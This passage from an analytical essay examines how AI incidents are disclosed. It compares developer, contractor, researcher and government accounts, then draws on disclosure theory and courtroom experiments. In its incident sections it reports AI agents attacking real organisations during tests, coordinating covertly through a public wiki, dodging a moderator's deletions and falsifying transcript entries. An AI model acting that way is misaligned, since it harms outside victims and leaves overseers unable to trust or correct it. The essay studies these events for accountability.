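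Anthropic had also promised to update the July report if any details changed. The only correction listed there, dated 3 August, concerns the name of the test in OpenAI's incident, so someone who finds only that page will still read the old explanation.

### The contractor's version

Irregular waited for its customers to comment before publishing its postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The postmortem concentrates on the exercise that led to the attack on the first company. In that exercise, a model plays a dishonest employee's accomplice. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name without noticing that it matched a real website. The machines had internet access, so several models occasionally targeted the real site.

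Irregular also mentions poor communication with customers about how each test was set up and the difficulty of monitoring the logs. Ordinary security tools flag almost everything in a hacking exercise. The real attacks occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

The criticism that this postmortem gives several incompatible causes is only partly fair, because accidents often happen only when several things go wrong. The matching name would have been harmless on a closed network, and better monitoring might have caught the attacks early.

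Irregular's account leaves unclear why internet access was available. It writes that it made access available unintentionally, but also that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic test. Either someone switched it on by mistake, or someone wanted it on and Anthropic didn't know. Anthropic's July report is also ambiguous, referring to both a "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration". A developer hiring a contractor needs to know which it was, because a technical check would catch a wrong setting, while a clearer contract might prevent a misunderstanding.

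The two companies also disagree about how many evaluation scenarios were involved. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, while Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. Irregular may be referring only to the matching name, but if so, its postmortem barely covers the package attack, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the four incidents.

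Irregular adds that the attacked site "lacked several common security practices", and concludes that the incident reveals little about any particular model. Anthropic's experiments undermine that conclusion, because its models differed considerably in how they responded to signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7, for example, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The site's owner might describe its security differently, but would have to identify itself to do so. Irregular also reports no evidence of a breach at any customer, but its customers are the AI developers, so this finding does not cover the victims.

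Meta's disclosure was much shorter. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026) reported that the company revealed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another organisation. Meta compared the incident to those already reported by other companies, in a statement carried by Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). It blamed the model's internet access on an error by its evaluation partner, according to *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026).

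That partner was apparently Irregular, which writes that models from a few of its customers targeted the same site. Meta's victim may be the company that Opus 4.7 attacked, or a different one. Because the affected organisations are unnamed, outsiders can't count them.

### A wiki whose moderator thought it was spam

According to Willison's timeline, AI agents began posting lists of links on DSEwiki, a little-used German wiki about programming, on 24 May. A moderator noticed the lists and started removing them as spam on 2 June. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. When the agents detected that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

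The agents belonged to OpenAI and were using the wiki as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity lasted roughly two months, though Willison's dates cover just under six weeks. The moderator had a record of every edit but apparently did not know who was behind them. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, traced the edits to OpenAI and published a report on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after that, as Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported.

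Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that OpenAI had known about the wiki incident since before the Hugging Face intrusion, because visitors from OpenAI's network addresses appeared on the wiki just before the edits stopped. This evidence is circumstantial but hard to explain otherwise. OpenAI's long technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion came out nine days before the researchers' report. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had excluded the wiki from what METR and Redwood Research could investigate.

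The omission affects what developers learn from the Hugging Face case. The accounts of that case concerned agents in hacking tests, so a developer might reasonably decide to fix only those tests. But the agents on the wiki had ordinary web-search tasks, so developers also need to watch for agents communicating during harmless work, and on websites the developer doesn't own.

The researchers could write their account without anyone's permission because a wiki's edit history is public, unlike a private company's server logs. A larger organisation can also investigate for itself. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published its own investigation on 5 October, along with a file of the edits it attributed to OpenAI's agents. The foundation found edits meant to turn a citation tool into a relay for fetching data from other sites, and failed attempts to misuse a note-taking service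 (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). For some of the agents, though, it could say only that OpenAI "likely" operated them.

### Visa forms and a government that could answer

Anthropic's models also submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's live website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Officials had processed none of them when Anthropic's reviewers found the activity. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the forms were incomplete and that the agents had turned to the real site after practice versions failed to load.

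The August forms came after Anthropic had published its July report and stopped its hacking tests. Its wider search had covered many tests outside cybersecurity, but in September the company ruled out only further cases of similar or greater severity. Anthropic may have considered unprocessed forms less serious, or the search may have missed them. It told US officials in early October.

Unlike a small company with weak passwords, the State Department had its own copies of the forms and is part of a government that can make rules for Anthropic. Within days, according to Cross, a White House task force demanded that AI companies disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents immediately and cooperate with law enforcement, calling this "not optional".

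The government used its position to demand reports from developers. That may do more for future victims than a second account of 20 visa forms would, but it adds nothing to what the public knows about this case. The Philadelphia police, by contrast, complained publicly about the false tip from another Anthropic model. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported their complaint while Anthropic was still planning to publish its report, so coverage included the delay in telling the police from the start.

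### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

One case shows how officials with the power to check a true but incomplete account can discredit it. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about twenty feet.

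Cruise first told journalists that another driver had hit the pedestrian and that its taxi had braked hard, but not that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. Staff knew about the dragging by early the next morning, but the company kept giving out the same statement. The pedestrian was too badly injured to correct it.

Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Its employees tried to play the full video but had trouble with the internet connection, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said it had seen the footage only up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

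Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. They found that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive. But in November 2024, in an agreement with federal prosecutors to settle a criminal case, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

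Other people saw the Cruise collision, and several agencies had the authority to ask for the video, but a break-in recorded in an Anthropic or OpenAI test transcript has no bystanders. The Cruise case still shows the risk of relying on an outside firm that the company chose and paid. Quinn Emanuel criticised its client severely, but Cruise later admitted more than the firm had been willing to conclude.

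### When one account may be enough

The best argument for letting the developer report alone is speed. Anthropic published seven days after starting its review, when the victims had only just heard of the intrusions. METR's first agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks, and other developers with the same open connection could not have waited that long for a report. But Anthropic blamed haste for its overconfident explanation and, in part, for missing an incident in its search. This is a reason to report in stages and explain the cause in a later report.

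Developers also hold evidence that nobody else has. Neither the security company nor the owner of the matching website could have run Mythos 5 again from the middle of the attack, though the website's owner probably knows more about the deleted records.

Privacy is the hardest argument to assess. A company whose systems an AI entered through a weak password has good reason to stay anonymous. In July, Anthropic said it was withholding the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations. But anonymity also protects the developer from being contradicted, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular reports that the victims asked for it. An unnamed company could still check the passages about its own losses before publication, or add a few lines of its own. Anthropic mentions working with two of the organisations on repairs, but does not mention working with them on the text.

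With no affected party to object, the corrections came from others who could see the evidence. Researchers used a public edit history to correct the account of the wiki incident, and regulators used a video to correct Cruise's account. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting its own account, but it found the missing transcripts because it had to assemble a collection for METR. Meta has announced no comparable review of its incident.

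## Theory: when rival reports reveal more than a single one

If a one-sided account stands until someone else with evidence contradicts it, it seems sensible to have two rivals report from the start. Economists have studied this idea since the 1980s, usually in the context of courts, where two parties who want to win argue before a judge who knows less than either of them. Three of their models show when biased reporters can tell readers as much as a neutral investigator would, or more. All three assume that nobody can forge evidence.

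### Silence as a confession

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies a reader who must make a decision and depends on people who know the facts and care about the outcome. These people can withhold facts but can't lie.

Suppose that Arden, the invented developer, knows how serious its agent's break-in at the supplier Mosswell was, on a scale from 1 to 10. Readers think every score is equally likely, and Arden wants them to believe the score is low. If readers took silence to mean the average score, 5.5, Arden would gain by publishing any score of 5 or less. Readers who understand this take silence to mean a score from 6 to 10, with an average of 8. Arden then gains by publishing a 6 or a 7 as well. The reasoning repeats until silence can only mean a 10. Economists call this unravelling, and it means a sufficiently sceptical reader needs no second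 reporter.

It breaks down if Arden might not know the score. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a formula for what readers should believe in that case. Adapted to this example, it is

belief after silence = [(1 − p) × 5.5 + p × h × m] / [(1 − p) + p × h]

where p is the chance that Arden knows the score, h is the share of scores it would hide and m is the average of those hidden scores. If p is one half, Arden can safely hide everything from 7 to 10, because readers who hear nothing will guess about 6.4. A developer therefore benefits from doubt about whether it has searched its own records.

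Milgrom and Roberts also considered readers who draw no conclusion from silence. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains that these readers learn only what somebody tells them, so they gain from hearing several parties with conflicting interests. Let x be the true score and y the score that readers currently believe. Arden wants y to be low, and Mosswell, which is seeking compensation, wants it to be high. If x < y, Arden publishes the proof, and if x > y, Mosswell does. If x = y, neither has a reason to speak, but readers already believe the true score.

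More generally, for every mistaken decision, at least one party must prefer the correct decision, know the truth and be able to prove it.

### Putting the burden of proof on whoever knows more

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who only listens to the two sides. The parties in this model sometimes have no evidence to show, so their silence is ambiguous. Shin found that listening is strictly better even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties.

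A simplified version shows why. An arbitrator has to decide whether Arden ignored a warning, and starts out thinking it equally likely that it did or didn't. If Arden is innocent, it can prove this with probability a = 0.9. If it is guilty, Mosswell can prove that with probability b = 0.3. Neither publishes proof against itself. When nobody proves anything, the probability that Arden is guilty is

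(1 − b) / [(1 − b) + (1 − a)] = 0.7 / 0.8 = 87.5%

The arbitrator should therefore find against Arden, which would probably have produced proof if it were innocent. This rule goes wrong only when Arden is innocent and can't prove it, which happens 5% of the time. An arbitrator working alone, who discovers the truth with the average probability of 0.6 and otherwise guesses, is wrong 20% of the time.

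In this version the error is the smaller of (1 − a)/2 and (1 − b)/2, so only the better-informed party's knowledge matters. If a and b are equal, the two procedures tie. In the earlier working paper, Shin (1996) traced the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information, unlike the arbitrator's, is worth more than the one before. Here, raising a from 0.1 to 0.2 changes nothing, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the error.

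For an AI incident, this suggests that readers should count missing information about training or earlier warnings against the developer, and missing information about customers' files against the affected party. But the result depends on how the parties produce evidence. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models one judge who compares the most favourable item from each side and another who averages a neutral sample. In this model, neither procedure is always better, because the parties know more but the neutral judge has no bias.

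### Paying people to look

So far, someone has already had the evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) asks who would take the trouble to look for it. In the model as Beniers and colleagues restate it, applied to the invented case, an insurer can make Arden pay more, make Mosswell pay more, or split the cost equally. A good reason to blame Arden exists with probability α, and a good reason to blame Mosswell exists independently with the same probability. Looking for either reason costs K and uncovers it, if it exists, with probability q, so each search succeeds with probability s = αq. If both reasons turn up, or neither does, the insurer splits the cost.

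The insurer can't base pay on the quality of the evidence, which is hard to verify in a contract, so it bases pay on the decision. Suppose it hires one advocate for each side and pays each a bonus w only if their side wins. An advocate wins by finding evidence when the other finds none, which has probability s(1 − s). The bonus must therefore satisfy s(1 − s)w ≥ K, so the smallest one that works is w = K / [s(1 − s)]. With this bonus, each advocate earns on average exactly the cost of the search.

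Now suppose one neutral person does both searches and gets the bonus if either side wins. Beniers and colleagues point out that conflicting findings cancel out, so finding both reasons is no better for the searcher than finding neither. One search produces a winner with probability s, and two searches do so with probability 2s(1 − s). The second search therefore adds only s(1 − 2s), and the bonus has to rise to K / [s(1 − 2s)]. If K is $1,000 and s is 0.4, the two advocates together cost $2,000 on average, while the neutral searcher costs $6,000. If s is 0.5 or higher, no bonus is large enough to motivate the second search.

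This argument against neutral investigators is weaker than it looks, because it applies to someone who gains only when the decision changes. An investigator who earns a salary and publishes the evidence itself has no such reason to stop after one discovery. The argument for advocates is stronger, because Arden and Mosswell each stand to gain from a settlement and don't need the insurer to pay them.

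Beniers and colleagues point out that timing complicates this. If Mosswell's advocate finds something early, Arden's advocate can then achieve an equal split at best, and will stop looking unless the insurer pays for an equal split too. Letting one side search first and the other respond is cheaper, but it takes longer or leaves more undiscovered.

### Ten facts about one break-in

Suppose there are ten facts worth knowing about the break-in at Mosswell. Four reflect badly only on Arden, such as its decision to carry on after two worrying tests. Three reflect badly only on Mosswell, such as the six days its staff took to notice. The other three reflect badly on both, such as the fact that staff at both companies knew the key was out of date and left it working.

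In this example, readers believe what they're told and don't ask what is missing. If the companies publish separately and both hold all the evidence, Mosswell reveals the four facts that hurt only Arden and Arden reveals the three that hurt only Mosswell, so readers learn seven facts. If Mosswell can see only one of Arden's four, readers learn four in total. If the companies write a joint report and each can veto any fact, the report may reveal none, because every fact hurts at least one company. A neutral investigator who finds each fact with probability 0.6 and publishes everything they find reveals six of the ten facts on average.

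| Situation | Separate accounts | Joint account, vetoes used | Neutral investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies hold all the evidence | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Mosswell sees one of the four facts that hurt only Arden | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| The same, and Arden can redact whatever hurts it | 4 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both hold everything, but six facts hurt both and two hurt each alone | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Both hold everything, and only one fact hurts both | 9 | 0 | 6 |
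| Both hold everything, and the investigator's chance is 0.8 | 7 | 0 | 8 |

With the original ten facts, separate accounts do better than the investigator when 4m + 3n > 10p. Here m is the share of Arden's four facts that Mosswell can see, n is the share of Mosswell's three that Arden can see, and p is the investigator's chance of finding each fact. If Arden can see all three of Mosswell's facts and p is 0.6, separate accounts do better only if Mosswell can see all four of Arden's, and they tie if it can see three. A company with only its own server logs is unlikely to see all four.

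The investigator finds six facts on average, but if each discovery is independent, there is about a one in six chance of finding four or fewer. Letting Arden redact the report can reduce the number far more than bad luck does. Seven of the ten facts hurt Arden in some way, and if it removes them all, an average of 1.8 remain. An investigator whose report can't be redacted can also add to the companies' accounts. When Mosswell sees little, the separate accounts reveal four facts and the investigator finds an average of 3.6 of the other six, for a total of 7.6.

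### What a veto hides

The zeros for the joint account are the worst case. Arden could accept one damaging sentence for each one Mosswell accepts, and three such trades would put six facts in the text. A veto also gives a company little protection if the other can publish the same fact alone the next day.

In *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams*, Onuchic and Ramos (2023) model what alert readers can infer when a group says nothing. The team holds one piece of evidence, which may be good news for one member and bad for another. Suppose there are two members, and the news is equally likely to be good or bad for each, independently of the other. If both must agree to publish, they do so only when the news is good for both. Readers who see nothing can't tell who objected, and the chance that the news was good for any particular member is still one in three. A member with bad news prefers that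 uncertainty to certain exposure, and so keeps blocking publication.

If either member can publish alone, readers know that silence means bad news for both. Onuchic and Ramos prove that full disclosure is the only stable outcome if and only if every member has that power. Under a veto, full disclosure could also be stable if readers assumed the worst of everybody after any silence, but they show that this belief doesn't fit how two people with vetoes would behave. Arden and Mosswell would therefore do well to write a joint account only if each keeps the right to publish separately.

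Onuchic and Ramos also found an advantage of vetoes. Good news about one member comes out only if the others have nothing to hide, so each has a reason to help the others do well. This might apply to a developer and its testing contractor, who work together before anything goes wrong, but hardly to a company whose systems an agent enters without warning.

### The price of publishing

Publishing a fact takes lawyers' time and may help a plaintiff or an intruder. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2016) adds a reporting cost to a contest between two opposed parties who both know the truth. Suppose readers will assume that the agent copied half of Mosswell's records unless told otherwise. If each company's reporting cost equals the benefit of shifting that belief by ten percentage points in its favour, neither will correct readers when the true share is between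 40 and 60%. If readers think shares near half are the most likely, the companies will therefore stay silent in the cases readers consider most likely.

Emons and Fluet show that a judge can sometimes do better by refusing to hear one side. Silence then counts against the side that is still heard, and the cases it leaves undisclosed may be ones that were unlikely anyway. A regulator could try this by demanding a report from the developer alone, though the calculation assumes that the developer knows everything relevant.

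Kartik and colleagues gave each party its own independent evidence and found that a second reporter can make the first less open. Suppose Arden's news is slightly better than what readers will infer from its silence. If Arden is the only reporter, correcting them may be worth the money. If Mosswell is also reporting, Arden can expect Mosswell's evidence to bring readers closer to the truth on average for free, so Arden stays silent. Mosswell reasons the same way, and readers can end up worse off than with a single reporter, even though the two parties want opposite things.

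The effect reverses when hiding costs more than publishing. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that the US road safety regulator imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A company facing penalties like that expects other people's evidence to count against it if it hides something, so another reporter makes it more forthcoming. The fine has to outweigh what the company would lose by publishing, and a small fine won't outweigh a large lawsuit. This is a good argument for combining rival accounts with a legal duty to report instead of choosing between them.

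Competition does not always lead to more information being revealed. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) found that its effect is ambiguous in general and depends on what information each sender can supply. In AI incidents, the parties often differ greatly in what they can supply.

### How well the assumptions fit AI incidents

Only some of the evidence from an AI incident can be checked. Mosswell can prove that somebody opened a file, but outsiders can't easily confirm that a transcript is complete, and in the Hugging Face case agents had falsified entries in some of their transcripts. Nobody can produce a model's motive as they could a document. These theoretical models of withheld facts also don't cover honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents.

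The parties' interests are not always opposed, either. Mosswell sells storage to Arden and may want to keep the contract. If it omits two of Arden's four facts for that reason, separate accounts based on all the evidence reveal five facts instead of seven, which is fewer than the investigator reveals. OpenAI was likewise a customer of the company its agents had attacked.

A company can pay another not to publish damaging information, even if the two have no other business together. Suppose publishing a fact would cost Arden $10 million in lost customers but add only $3 million to Mosswell's compensation. If Arden pays Mosswell any amount between those two for a promise not to publish, both companies are better off and readers are worse off. The three models leave out such payments, although a private settlement is an obvious opportunity to make one.

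Readers also need to know what is missing before they can hold silence against anyone. Nobody outside OpenAI could ask it about its agents' edits to the German wiki until somebody had connected the agents with the company. When an incident is public, it would help to have a fixed list of questions about the first warning, the number of agents, their exact instructions and the data the agents reached. Readers would then see any blank answer and could start the unravelling themselves. They would still need to be as sceptical as the theory requires, which experiments can test.

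### When both sides want silence

Weak security is the subject that both reports are most likely to leave out. Arden and Mosswell could each blame the other for leaving the old key in use, but doing so would invite a reply about its own part. Neither wants to advertise a weakness that it may not have fixed everywhere. They can therefore share an interest in staying silent about security even when their interests conflict over compensation.

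The ten-fact count understates the problem because it weights every fact equally. A third company can learn more from how two organisations came to tolerate an old key than from how long one of them took to notice an intruder. If the three shared facts count double, the total is 13, and separate accounts still reveal at most seven. The investigator now reveals more than they do, 7.8 on average, even though both companies hold all the evidence.

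Shared silence isn't inevitable, since Hugging Face disclosed that the agents had opened a file of its secrets and OpenAI admitted that it had missed warnings. Other organisations may also have reasons to speak, as Modal did. If one of Mosswell's other customers could see two of the three shared facts, it might well publish them, and nine of the ten facts would then be public. But customers rarely see a supplier's logs, and they usually know at most that their records were taken.

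## Experiments on partisan and neutral fact-finding

Psychologists and economists have tested parts of this theory on people since the 1970s, mostly by comparing two ways of running a trial. In an adversarial procedure, usual in English-speaking countries, each side finds and presents evidence while the judge listens. In an inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, the judge leads the search for evidence. Separate accounts of an AI incident resemble an adversarial trial, and a neutral investigation resembles an inquisitorial one.

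### A clue for the side in the right

*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) tested which procedure better revealed a hidden fact. A referee had to decide between two players, one of whom ought to lose and knew a discrediting fact. In the adversarial version, the players controlled all the evidence and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the players were only witnesses.

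The inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions when only the player in the wrong knew about the discrediting fact. The result reversed completely when the experimenters gave the other player a clue about it.

This fits the AI incidents fairly well. Mosswell, the invented supplier, would need only a hint that the two earlier tests took place to start asking about them, even without Arden's records. Hugging Face had such a hint in the address of an OpenAI server, while the moderator of the German wiki apparently had none. Separate accounts might therefore be much more informative if the developer gave the affected party a bare list of the tests it had run in the previous few months. The inquisitorial result is harder to apply because the referee controlled the whole inquiry, whereas an outside investigator of an AI company may see only what the terms of access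 allow.

Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used the same data to study cases in which the decisive fact never came out. In Shin's model, an arbitrator who only listens should do better in these cases, because silence counts against the better-informed side. But in the experiment, inquisitorial referees were more accurate. Adversarial referees were more inclined to split the disputed sum equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole had predicted. Perhaps the referees didn't hold silence against the better-informed player as firmly as Shin's arbitrator does. Someone reading two conflicting company reports may be just as tempted to assume that the truth lies halfway between them, even when one company knows far more.

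### The same evidence in partisan and neutral hands

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had 104 first-year law students investigate a fictional stabbing in which the only issue was self-defence. Each student bought facts from the experimenters, at a price that rose with every purchase, and chose which ones to pass on to the judge. Half the students were partisans, who had to advance one man's interests and believed their pay depended partly on the verdict. The others were neutrals, who had to help the judge reach a fair decision.

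Partisans reported almost nothing that hurt their own side, while neutrals reported nearly the same mix of facts they had found. The students acting as partisans searched harder than neutrals only when they were losing, although defenders of adversarial trials often argue that partisans search harder in general. When a quarter of the facts favoured their side, partisans bought 26 facts on average and neutrals about 20. When half or more did, there was no reliable difference in the number bought.

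The researchers then paired the students' choices to see what mix of evidence a judge would receive. The table gives the approximate share of that evidence that favoured one side, side A.

| Share favouring A in what the students found | Passed on by two partisans | Passed on by A's partisan and a neutral | Passed on by two neutrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36% | 33% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
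| 75% | 64% | 88% | 75% |

Simple arithmetic almost reproduces the 36%. Partisans with the weaker case who faced another partisan bought an average of 27.5 facts, of which a quarter, about 7, helped them. Partisans with the stronger case stopped at 17, of which three quarters, about 13, helped them. If each side passes on only what helps it, 7 of the 20 facts the judge receives, or 35%, favour the weaker case.

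Two partisan reports can therefore make a one-sided case look more balanced than it is. Lind and colleagues see some benefit in this, because the first facts found may be unrepresentative, and the weaker side's extra effort corrects for that. But if the first facts were representative, the judge underestimates the stronger case. Suppose most of the evidence about the break-in at Mosswell points to mistakes by Arden. Arden then has a reason to keep looking for weaknesses in Mosswell's security, and a reader who counts the points on each side will think the two companies share the blame more evenly than they do.

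The combination of one partisan and one neutral fact-finder is the most worrying for AI incidents. It is roughly what readers get when a developer and an outside investigator both publish and the affected party stays anonymous, as Anthropic's victims did. The neutral's evidence did not cancel the partisan's, and the combined evidence leaned towards the partisan's side whatever the students had found. These figures pool the facts from both reports without weighting them, but a reader who knows which report is neutral can give it more weight.

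Partisan pairs also produced no more evidence overall. The judge received between 18 and 21 different facts on average under every arrangement, with no reliable difference between them. The experiment shows no sign of the slight advantage that separate accounts had in the ten-fact example, even though the members of each pair shared a pool of facts, which an AI developer and its victim can rarely do.

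In an earlier experiment, the same researchers found that decision makers who started out biased were less influenced by that bias when two rival presenters gave the facts than when one person did. This might matter for readers who already trust or distrust a particular AI company.

### Small fines and open replies

The law students could leave facts out but not make them up, whereas Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, let advisers lie. They asked 324 students to solve maths problems with two possible answers. Before each problem, two students saw the correct answer and recommended one of the options to the rest of their group, typically eleven people. One adviser earned 50 cents for every listener who got the problem right, and the other earned the same for every listener who got it wrong. The listeners knew that the advisers had opposing incentives but not which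 one was paid for correct answers.

Competition alone generally left listeners no better off than a control group who worked without advice. The paper's abstract is more favourable to competition because listeners did benefit when both advisers told the truth.

Fines had a much larger effect. A $15 fine for lying raised the chance of a truthful statement by 44%, and there was no significant difference between fines of $15, $5 and $1. The effect of the $1 fine is odd, because an adviser who fooled all eleven listeners would earn $5.50 and could easily afford to lose a dollar. In Kartik and colleagues' model, a penalty works only if it outweighs the gain from hiding something, which suggests that such a small fine would do little. Students may dislike being fined for lying whatever the amount, but a company facing a large lawsuit is more likely to weigh the fine against what it would gain by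 lying.

Checking the advisers' statements without fining the advisers did not make them more honest. It still helped the listeners, because the experimenters replaced any false statement they caught with the correct answer.

In another version, the advisers gave reasons for their answers and replied to each other over three rounds. The adviser who profited from mistakes lied every time, but listeners who read the exchange still made better decisions than the control group. A reply to a specific claim may therefore be more useful than a second report that does not address it. A short published exchange between OpenAI and the METR and Redwood investigators could have helped readers decide between their explanations of the attack on Hugging Face, although the cause of an agent's behaviour is much harder to check than the answer to a maths problem.

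Readers also have to be willing to compare the two reports. Boudreau and McCubbins mention an earlier experiment in which 97% of people chose to receive information from others when it was free, half when it carried a small cost, and 4% when it carried a larger one. Reading two long technical reports takes hours, so many people will probably read only one of them, or a news story about it.

### Honest people on opposite sides

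Two accounts of the same event can differ even when nobody lies. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review experiments they ran with colleagues on people who take sides in a dispute. In the best known of these, students played the two parties to a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both sides read the same file, forecast what the judge would award, said what they thought a fair settlement would be, and then tried to negotiate one.

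Students playing the injured motorcyclist predicted a higher award, and named a higher fair settlement, than students playing the driver. The further apart two opponents' figures were, the less likely they were to settle. This was not just a bargaining tactic, because an over-optimistic forecast can lead the person who believes it to reject a good settlement. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, likewise found that negotiators' ideas of fairness favoured their own side, in a task where failing to agree led to a strike that cost both sides money.

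The bias seems to come from how people weigh evidence as they read it. When students learned which side they were on only after reading the file, their views were closer together and more of them settled. Arden and Mosswell can't arrange this for their own staff, who know from the first night whom they work for, but they could agree on the timeline before anyone claims damages. A neutral investigator could also be the first to read both sets of logs.

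Babcock and Loewenstein report that correcting the bias can reduce the number of failed negotiations, for instance by having each negotiator list the weaknesses in their own case. A company could do the same before it publishes its report. This would cost little, though its lawyers might object to creating the list.

The review also covers a non-experimental study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side tended to compare its district with others that suited its argument. These choices may have been tactical, but AI companies can choose their comparisons in the same way. For example, Meta's comparison of its break-in to incidents that other developers had already reported made the break-in sound more ordinary.

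### Witnesses and experts who acquire a side

An investigator also depends on what people remember. Sheppard and Vidmar (1980), in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, showed students a film of a fight, had other students playing lawyers interview them, and asked them to testify a week after the film. They ran the study twice, with 52 witnesses and then 51. Both times, witnesses whose interviewer worked for one of the fighters tended to slant their testimony in that fighter's favour. People who had not seen the film then disagreed about the facts and who was responsible, depending on which testimony they heard.

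The results depended heavily on the interviewer's personality. Partisan interviewers who scored low on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate other people, often obtained testimony that hurt their own client. The researchers think professional lawyers would have a stronger effect than untrained students, but they accept that real procedures may have safeguards their simulation lacked.

Questioning by lawyers can change what witnesses say about an AI incident, though it does not change an agent's logs. Only OpenAI's staff can explain why the people on call in June thought the test could continue, and they would be relying partly on memory. If a company's lawyers talk to those people first, a later investigator may hear a slightly different account that the witnesses sincerely believe. It would therefore be sensible for staff to write down what they remember before any interview.

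Professional experts can also be biased towards the side that hires them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score how dangerous the offenders were. Some experts believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers recruited experienced practitioners from several states by offering a two-day workshop in exchange for the consulting work.

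The files came from four real cases. Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them rated the offenders as a greater threat than those who thought the defence had. The gap was much wider on the scoring method that left more to the expert's judgement, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports.

In a real trial, lawyers can pick an expert who already agrees with them. Here the researchers decided who would work for which side, so that explanation doesn't apply. They compared the two sides only with each other, so the study can't show how far either group strayed from what an expert with no client would have written. Murrie told UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* that the adversarial process sometimes distorts the truth it is supposed to uncover, but he did not accuse the experts of dishonesty.

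This is the most relevant of these experiments for a developer that hires an outside firm. The firm may favour its client without meaning to, even if the client never asks for a change. Quinn Emanuel's finding that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive at Cruise might be an example, though one case can't prove it. This bias is probably smaller in a count of agents or a list of files than in a judgement about whether the model or the test setup was at fault. Readers should therefore be more cautious about a hired investigator's view of causes than about its figures. Having someone other than the developer hire and pay the firm might reduce the bias, but an investigator that still depends on the developer for access has another reason to be lenient.

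### From the courtroom to the next incident

Most of the people in these experiments were students who worked for an hour or two for small sums. Murrie's experts were the main exception. A company writing about an AI incident may face years of litigation, which could strengthen the bias, but colleagues, regulators and journalists may challenge a slanted draft, which could weaken it.

The courtroom setting is a greater problem for anyone applying these results. A judge has to choose between two parties, so the researchers could measure whether the judge chose correctly or whether the evidence favoured one side. An engineer at a third company may not care who was to blame for the old key, and could use a report that is quite unfair to Mosswell as long as it explains how to find such keys.

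None of these experiments measured whether anyone prevented a later accident, and none had two opponents write a single text that either could veto. The study of construction employees came closer to measuring prevention because it asked them to suggest corrective actions, but nobody tested whether those actions worked. Researchers could give teams of engineers separate, joint or neutral reports on the same simulated break-in, then have an AI agent try to break into the systems each team had repaired. This would be fairly cheap and would measure prevention directly.

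## How transport accident boards use the companies involved

In the courtroom experiments, a neutral fact-finder either worked alone or competed with partisans. Transport accident boards instead have engineers from the companies involved gather facts under a neutral investigator, then leave before anyone starts writing the conclusions. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calls this the party system. The board investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents.

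The NTSB relies on the companies partly because it is small. According to its *The Party System*, updated in March 2025, the board has about 400 staff for some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year and 500 accidents of other kinds. In a speech, *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, the former chairman doubted that the board could finish its investigations on time without the parties' experts unless it had far more money.

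### From the crash site to the vote

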